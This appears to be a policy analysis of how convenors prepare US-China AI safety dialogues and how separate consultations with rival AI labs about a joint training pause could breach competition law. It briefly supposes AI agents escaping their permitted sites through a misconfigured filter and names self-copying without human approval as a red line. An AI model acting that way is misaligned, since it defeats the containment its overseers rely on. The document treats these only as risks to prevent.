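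Even if Track II did make the difference, this would support years of joint discussion. It would not be evidence for private consultations beforehand.

### Scientists' dialogues and the organisers' guide

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists instead of security experts. Participants first met in Britain in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. In Beijing they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Each meeting ended with a statement that participants signed as individuals.

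Somebody has to draft a joint statement and collect objections to it, much as Carter's team did at Camp David. If the organisers discussed a draft with Chinese and Western scientists separately, they learned something about what each group would sign. The published statements record what the scientists agreed, but the organisers have released little about how the scientists reached agreement.

The organisers' guide by Guest and colleagues does not list meeting each party beforehand among its best practices. It advises against bargaining, and a convenor who opened by asking the parties for their limits would invite it.

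Questions about the agenda can also turn into bargaining. Suppose a convenor had asked Chinese officials in early 2024 what they wanted to discuss in Geneva. They could have answered that they would talk about AI accidents only if the Americans talked about export controls. That answer would have been useful, but it would also have been an opening bid, and the officials might have dropped the condition if nobody had asked. The convenor could reduce this risk by asking first about things that neither side can trade, such as what the delegation means by "accident". A delegate may also find it easier to admit confusion to a convenor than to a rival.

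### Polls and documents instead of interviews

A convenor can learn something about both sides from a poll, without a private meeting. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, polled experts on twelve topics. A poll is quick and lets the convenor compare many topics on the same scale.

Average ratings can mislead the convenor. Suppose ten experts rate accident warnings from 1 to 5 as a subject for talks. Nine give it 4 and one gives it 1, so the average is 3.7. If the dissenter is the only one who has worked with state B's security service, his answer may matter more than the other nine, because that service can block a warning system by itself. The convenor needs to know who he is and ask him privately why he gave that rating.

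Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 AI policies and corporate governance documents from the US and China for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2025 report on promising topics for dialogues between the two countries. They read the documents in the original languages and sorted the contents by the risks each document raised and the ways of governing AI it proposed, using categories adapted from an existing archive of AI rules. They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about algorithmic transparency and system reliability, and support for involving many kinds of people and organisations in governance.

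This method has two advantages over an interview. Nobody can slant an answer to influence the convenor, because the documents were written for other purposes, and other researchers can check the coding. But governments and companies publish what they want others to read. Two governments can both publish calls for reliable AI and still disagree about whether a failure in a private company should concern a foreign country.

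Documents are also missing where a convenor may need them most. Schneider said that the United States had published policies on military AI, but the American team was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones. A convenor would have had few documents to compare on that subject, yet the two teams discussed it for years.

| Method | Who sees the answers | What a convenor can learn | What she will probably miss |
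|---|---|---|---|
| Memos between delegations | Both delegations | How each side understands a technical problem | Anything one side wants to hide from the other |
| Scenarios written by each side | Both delegations | What each side fears | What each side would do about it |
| Expert poll | The pollster, then readers of the results | Which topics look promising | Why somebody objects, and whether the objection can block a deal |
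| Document comparison | Everyone | Where public positions overlap | Unpublished positions, and room for compromise |
| Private consultation | The convenor | Reasons, worries and perhaps limits | Whether the answers are true |

The easier methods are worth using first. If the convenor reads the documents and a poll before she meets B's delegates, she can spend their half-day together on questions that only the delegates can answer.

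### Official talks in 2026

Trump and Xi announced at their Beijing summit in May 2026 that their governments would resume an official AI dialogue. In July, Hass urged both sides to align their agendas and expectations before the talks, to avoid repeating the Biden administration's mistake.

By September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent had led an exchange on AI in New York during the eighth round of US-China trade consultations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue between the two sides. It was the first within the trade consultations, but the two governments had already met in Geneva to discuss AI.

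At their Washington summit soon afterwards, the leaders agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold the next exchange in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two governments used different names for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House as saying that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry's account still called it AI.

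Lack of time seems to have been part of the problem. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations as saying that the September schedule had been very tight and that the two countries would take up specific questions in November. The commentary suggests that they start by defining a major risk. They would then have to settle which incidents a country must report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if it doesn't. The convenor of the accident-warning talks is asking her delegations much the same questions.

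Yuyuan Tantian also mentioned talking to third-party organisations that shuttle between China and the United States. It did not name them or say whether they carry messages, arrange meetings or ask governments what they would accept, but no other public account of these talks comes as close to describing a go-between.

A convenor who wanted to consult the Chinese government would also have had to find new contacts. The foreign ministry had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. On 8 October 2026, a reporter asked the ministry's spokeswoman when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Bessent and He, who had led the September exchange, are best known for their work on trade and finance. Officials who had learned to discuss AI accidents in 2024 may have had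 little say by then.

Preparation for the November meeting looks more thorough. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two teams had discussed the agenda, participants and topics several times, online and in person, and had set the meeting for 27 November. This is the groundwork Hass had asked for, but the two governments did it together, so it was not a private consultation.

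Several basic questions were still open in mid-November. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times reported that Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told AFP that the value of the incident channel would depend on what counts as an incident and who staffs each end. The dispute over technology controls had also resumed. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips on 16 November, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Even when the agenda has been agreed in advance, another ministry can change the mood a few days before the meeting.

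Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that, in the Chinese account, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control, and that the Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI.

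An unofficial convenor could usefully ask Chinese participants in private what they believe Xi agreed to, and whether the agreement covers every military use of AI or only decisions to start an operation. In a joint session, they would probably repeat the published wording.

It is unclear whether the official dialogue met on 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri described it as upcoming in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) and suggested that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

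### Missing evidence on private consultations

None of these public accounts describes a convenor who met the American and Chinese sides separately to learn what each would accept. This is only slight evidence that such meetings never happen. If half of all AI dialogues began with these consultations, and organisers mentioned them publicly in one in ten of those cases, then finding no mention of them for a particular dialogue would lower the chance that they took place only from 50 to about 47 percent.

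The people who could fill this gap are mostly the organisers. They could report whether they met each side alone, for how long and why, without revealing what either side told them. They would also need to cover dialogues that failed, since organisers are more likely to hold a public webinar about one that lasted. Somebody would also have to record what each delegation expected before the private meeting and again just before the joint session. If the two delegations' expectations converged only in dialogues with private meetings, that would be the first direct evidence that consultations can prevent a mismatch like the one in Geneva.

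## Consulting rival labs separately under competition law

A convenor breaks a promise if she tells country B that country A said in private it would accept seven days. If she tells a lab's rivals how long that lab would suspend a risky kind of training, she may also help them break competition law (called antitrust law in the US), which forbids companies to agree on matters where they ought to compete. Rival labs can make such an agreement through a go-between without ever meeting.

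### How labs differ from states

Labs compete for customers and staff, and sometimes on safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks recruits who chose the company for one of its responsible practices to tell the employers they turned down. He claims that those employers take much more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done this. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's account in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and worries that some recruits may name a practice only to please Anthropic. An agreement between labs on common practices might raise standards at the most careless labs, but it could also remove a reason for any lab to do better than the others.

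Labs also have trade secrets, which American law protects only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. An engineer who explains an unpublished training method to a convenor who hasn't signed a confidentiality agreement may weaken his employer's claim to it. A written agreement with each lab is therefore worth having, although it doesn't make an exchange between labs lawful if competition law prohibits it.

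Managers answer to investors as well. Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Once a lab's shares trade publicly, news of a long pause could move their price, and a convenor who heard of it early might hold inside information. Some investors are also rivals. Microsoft, which develops its own models, owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and has rights to its intellectual property until 2032, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. If the convenor consults both companies, she shouldn't count their answers as two independent opinions.

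Finally, a signed agreement between labs to slow down may be unenforceable, because courts don't enforce contracts that unlawfully restrain competition. The agreement could instead serve mainly as evidence against the labs that signed it. Labs should otherwise be easier to deal with than rival governments, since a court can hold a lab to a contract but no court can make either government keep its word.

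### Unofficial talks that have included labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent scientists and policy experts to Geneva in July and October 2023 to meet Chinese AI experts, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions, according to Firstpost (2024). Both outlets were summarising a January 2024 Financial Times report, the source of nearly everything publicly known about these meetings.

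The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the meetings. The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024) reports that the group's founder, Salman Shaikh, told the Financial Times that the main aim was to underline the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities of widely used AI models. The newsletter Ben's Bites adds that White House, British and Chinese officials knew about the meetings. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Google DeepMind did not attend, although Google DeepMind was briefed.

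The only competing companies in the accounts of Geneva were thus on the same side. If a convenor treated OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere as one Western delegation and asked them together what they could accept from China, they would in law be three rivals discussing their plans. The briefing for DeepMind shows that a lab can have a private conversation about a dialogue without attending it, but whoever briefs a lab need not ask what it would accept. A mediation firm may well have consulted each side before the first meeting, but none of these accounts describes it doing so.

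Chinese companies did take part in a more recent exchange. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from before the May 2026 Beijing summit, mentions talks between Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research executive, and people from Tsinghua and major Chinese AI companies. They discussed frontier model safety, technical guardrails and strategic stability. A retired executive like Mundie is a safer participant than a serving one because he has no current product plans to reveal, but he also knows less about what a lab would do now.

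That same month, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) urged the US government to work closely with frontier developers in its talks with China, because the developers know their products best, but to keep in mind that these companies have their own interests.

Labs also exchange information without diplomats. Several of the largest American developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people misusing them, and capabilities that cause concern. The agreement covers dangers that have already come to light and doesn't commit any member to build or release models more slowly.

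### The calls to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for labs to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that each lab give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that labs in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* in The Indian Express.

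Altman and Musk may not have agreed to the same thing. Altman promised to adopt embedded evaluators. Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A private consultation could have brought out this difference, which matters a great deal if training a model is dangerous, and not only selling it.

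Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in California on behalf of other subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down together, and that customers will get fewer improvements for the same price. They don't object to a lab slowing down by itself. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone.

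Labs can respond to such a suit by pointing to what they do separately. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules, each citing his own company's decision to pause testing or release of models that did not meet its safety standards.

### How a convenor becomes a hub

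In a hub-and-spoke agreement, competitors coordinate through a third party. The third party is the hub, its separate dealings with each competitor are the spokes, and the agreement among the competitors is the rim. To hold the competitors liable for agreeing with each other under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, a plaintiff has to prove the rim, because without it there are only separate arrangements with the same third party.

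The plaintiff doesn't need written proof of the rim, meaning the agreement among the competitors themselves. A court can infer it if the competitors acted in parallel, if acting alone would have been against each one's interest, and if each had reason to believe that the others were doing the same.

The leading modern case is *Toys "R" Us v. FTC*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2000. Warehouse clubs had begun to sell toys cheaply, and Toys "R" Us asked the big manufacturers to stop supplying the clubs with the toys it stocked. No manufacturer wanted to lose the clubs' growing business to competitors, so each would agree only if the others did. Toys "R" Us passed each one's assurances on to the others. The court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that the manufacturers had agreed with each other through the retailer, although each had dealt mainly with Toys "R" Us.

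A convenor could easily repeat this sequence while trying to make AI safer. Suppose labs P, Q and R all train AI agents by letting them act on the live internet, and all three worry that an agent will escape. Avoiding that risk by pausing is worth 5 points to each lab. A lab that paused alone would lose customers worth 10 points, but if all three paused, each would lose only 2 points. No lab will pause alone, because it would end up 5 points worse off, but each would gain 3 points from a joint pause.

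The convenor meets labs P, Q and R separately. P says it could stop this training for twelve weeks, Q for six and R for three, each on condition that the other two stop as well. At this point, no lab has agreed to anything with another. She then tells each of them that all three could accept three weeks, and the following Monday they all stop.

P, Q and R have acted in parallel, each would have lost by acting alone, and each knew from her that the others were willing. A court could infer an agreement among the labs (the rim) from this, even if she never named a lab or revealed that P had offered twelve weeks. Telling the parties only that their limits overlap gives away little bargaining power, but here it also gives each lab the assurance it was waiting for, that the others are willing.

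She differs from Toys "R" Us because she doesn't trade with the labs and gains nothing from the pause. American courts have mostly dealt with hubs that buy from the spokes or sell to them. These differences might help her if somebody sued her personally, but they would help the labs less, because the labs' liability rests on what they agreed with each other.

A plaintiff must prove more than an agreement, because the Sherman Act forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare limits on output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They apply the same rule to an exchange of information without an agreement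 to act on it.

If a court saw the three-week pause as a bare limit on output, it would not consider arguments about safety. Even under the rule of reason, it might not count safety as a relevant benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act doesn't allow companies to argue that competition is itself a bad idea. Labs that say competition is making them reckless are close to making the same argument.

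In recent cases about pricing software, two federal appeals courts asked whether the software pools non-public information from competitors, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The claim can go ahead if it does, but not if the software works on each client's data separately. Steptoe's *antitrust and ai agreements beyond price fixing* warns that a shared AI tool can act as a hub in this way for other business secrets too. By analogy, a convenor who drafts a proposal from the labs' private answers is pooling their information, but one who takes a public proposal to each lab in turn is not. The court cases are about prices, so the analogy is imperfect, but it gives her another reason to write her options before she meets anybody.

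### Stricter rules in Europe

European Union law reaches further, because Article 101 of the EU treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Competitors can commit one simply by exchanging information that helps them predict what each other will do. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough. It also presumed that a company that hears a competitor's plans and stays in the market will take them into account. A lab that receives such information unasked should therefore object openly or report it, since silence can look like consent.

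The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply the same reasoning to exchanges through a third party. They list future product characteristics that matter to consumers among the most sensitive subjects, and these could easily include what a lab's next model will be able to do. Competitors can still defend a restriction if it brings benefits, passes a fair share of them to consumers, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in place.

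AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for makers of plastic additives, collected their sales data and encouraged them to compromise when they quarrelled. The European Commission fined it even though it sold no additives, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2015. AC-Treuhand knew that it was serving a price-fixing cartel and took payment for it, so an honest convenor is in a much better position, but she can't rely on being outside the industry. Since 2022, China's competition law has also forbidden companies to organise an unlawful agreement between others or give it substantial help.

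European authorities have also punished companies that worked together on a socially useful technology. German carmakers lawfully worked together to develop systems that clean diesel exhaust, but then agreed not to clean it better than the law required. Clubic puts the resulting fines at about a billion dollars. It also reports that Roger Alford, a former senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks labs could be accused of manipulating quality if they agreed not to deploy safety measures. A common safety standard therefore carries much less legal risk if it is a minimum that any lab may exceed.

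### The argument that labs need no exemption

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain kinds of safety conversation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A narrow waiver might protect the convenor's private meetings with the labs, but would not necessarily protect the slowdown itself.

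Many antitrust specialists think labs can cooperate on safety without either. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, as saying antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who led the division in September 2026, took a similar view and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk to them. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that labs have more room for joint work than the debate suggests.

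Others doubt the labs' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption greatly alarmed him, because the combination would protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which had taken part in the Geneva meetings, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under a waiver.

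Most of these people are defending safety cooperation in general, not a joint pause. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, goes further, arguing that agreements which prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. Under this doctrine, competitors may accept a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. If P, Q and R were jointly testing a new way to contain their agents, for example, they might agree not to train agents on the live internet until the test ended. That would be easier to defend than a promise to slow down for its own sake. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge made the same point when he criticized the September appeals, saying that the labs could have talked about developing joint safety protocols, and any delay would then have been a consequence.

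Lawrence may be right, but the doctrine protects a pause only as far as the project needs it. If the test takes three weeks and the labs stop for six months, they will have trouble justifying the rest of the pause.

Labs could judge such cases more easily if the American antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, had current guidelines. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, but had not published one by July, according to AI Central. In September the Justice Department was considering new guidance on AI safety. The nearest model is a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that companies sharing technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement would cover a warning about an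 escaped agent more easily than a discussion of release dates.

A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous replies from antitrust experts. Most of them opposed an exemption, but several wanted letters or other guidance. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could do the work under existing law.

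None of this guidance binds private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses under American law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies partial protection. If they notify the agencies of a qualifying joint research project, courts judge it under the rule of reason and limit damages to the actual loss. A joint test of containment methods might qualify, but an agreement only to stop training almost certainly would not.

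### Preparing talks on a risky kind of training

The convenor can still consult P, Q and R separately if she does not ask what pause each would accept. She can ask them about the danger, the lessons they have learned from past accidents, and the evidence that would show the training is safe. The table gives rough guidance, but no court or agency has approved these particular questions.

| What she wants to know | Lower risk | Higher risk |
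|---|---|---|
| Whether a pause is practical | "When you last stopped this training, what did you have to shut down?" | "When will you next stop, and for how long?" |
| How long a safety check takes | "In past checks, was it days, weeks or months?" | "How many weeks could you spare before your next release?" |
| How common escapes are | Past incidents, as a range that covers all the labs | Each lab's count, with the model and the date |
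| What would make training safer | "What should a containment test measure?" | "How much computing power have you set aside for this training?" |
| Whether labs would support a limit | "What rule should the government impose on everyone?" | "What would you do if the other two did the same?" |

Past practice is safer to share than future plans because a competitor can do less with it, but it can still reveal those plans. If Q stops this training for two weeks before every release and has just stopped, its rivals can guess that a release is about two weeks away. The convenor should leave out recent events or wait until the release has happened.

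Aggregate figures can reveal individual answers when so few companies contribute. If the convenor reported that the three labs would accept an average of seven weeks, P could subtract its own twelve from the total of twenty-one and learn that Q and R had offered nine between them. American agencies used to treat a survey as safe if a third party ran it, the data were over three months old, and each figure came from at least five companies, none of which contributed more than a quarter of it. They withdrew that standard in 2023, but lawyers still find it a useful check. A survey of the four labs in the California suit would fail it because it would include too few companies. The convenor could add smaller developers and universities to the survey, or publish only conclusions about the technology.

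An antitrust lawyer who works for none of the labs should read the questions beforehand, attend the meetings and stop any discussion that turns to the labs' plans. The lawyer can't make an unlawful exchange lawful, and engineers may speak less freely with a lawyer present. It also helps to send engineers and safety staff instead of product managers, since engineers and safety staff can discuss a containment failure without knowing the release schedule.

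The convenor's funding may also become an issue. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, attacked the evaluator METR as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Townhall opinion column hostile to the labs' proposals. Whether or not the accusation is fair, Q and R would have reason to hesitate before confiding in a convenor who took money from P's investors, and a plaintiff would ask about that funding.

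After the private meetings, she sends the same short report to all three labs and the Justice Department. She might write that agents went outside their permitted sites in five to ten of the training runs the labs had reviewed, and that most escapes began with a badly configured filter. She leaves out who is willing to pause. Each lab then decides alone what to do and records its reasons. P might stop for a month and Q for a week, while R repairs its filter and carries on.

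That is less than the three-week pause all of them would have accepted, and R's customers may now have the fastest-improving product. If the labs still want a common pause, the safest approach is to ask the government to require it. American law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. The convenor could help each lab explain to officials what limit it would support, and the officials could set one for all labs, including those that were never in the talks.

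Having an official chair the talks would not be enough to protect the labs under competition law. Amodei suggested that the US government mediate discussions between labs or at least enable them, and there is now a forum where it might do so. Companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But in 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had kept petrol prices artificially high, although they said federal officials had known and approved. If three labs agreed on three weeks, an official's informal approval would give them little more protection than the convenor could.
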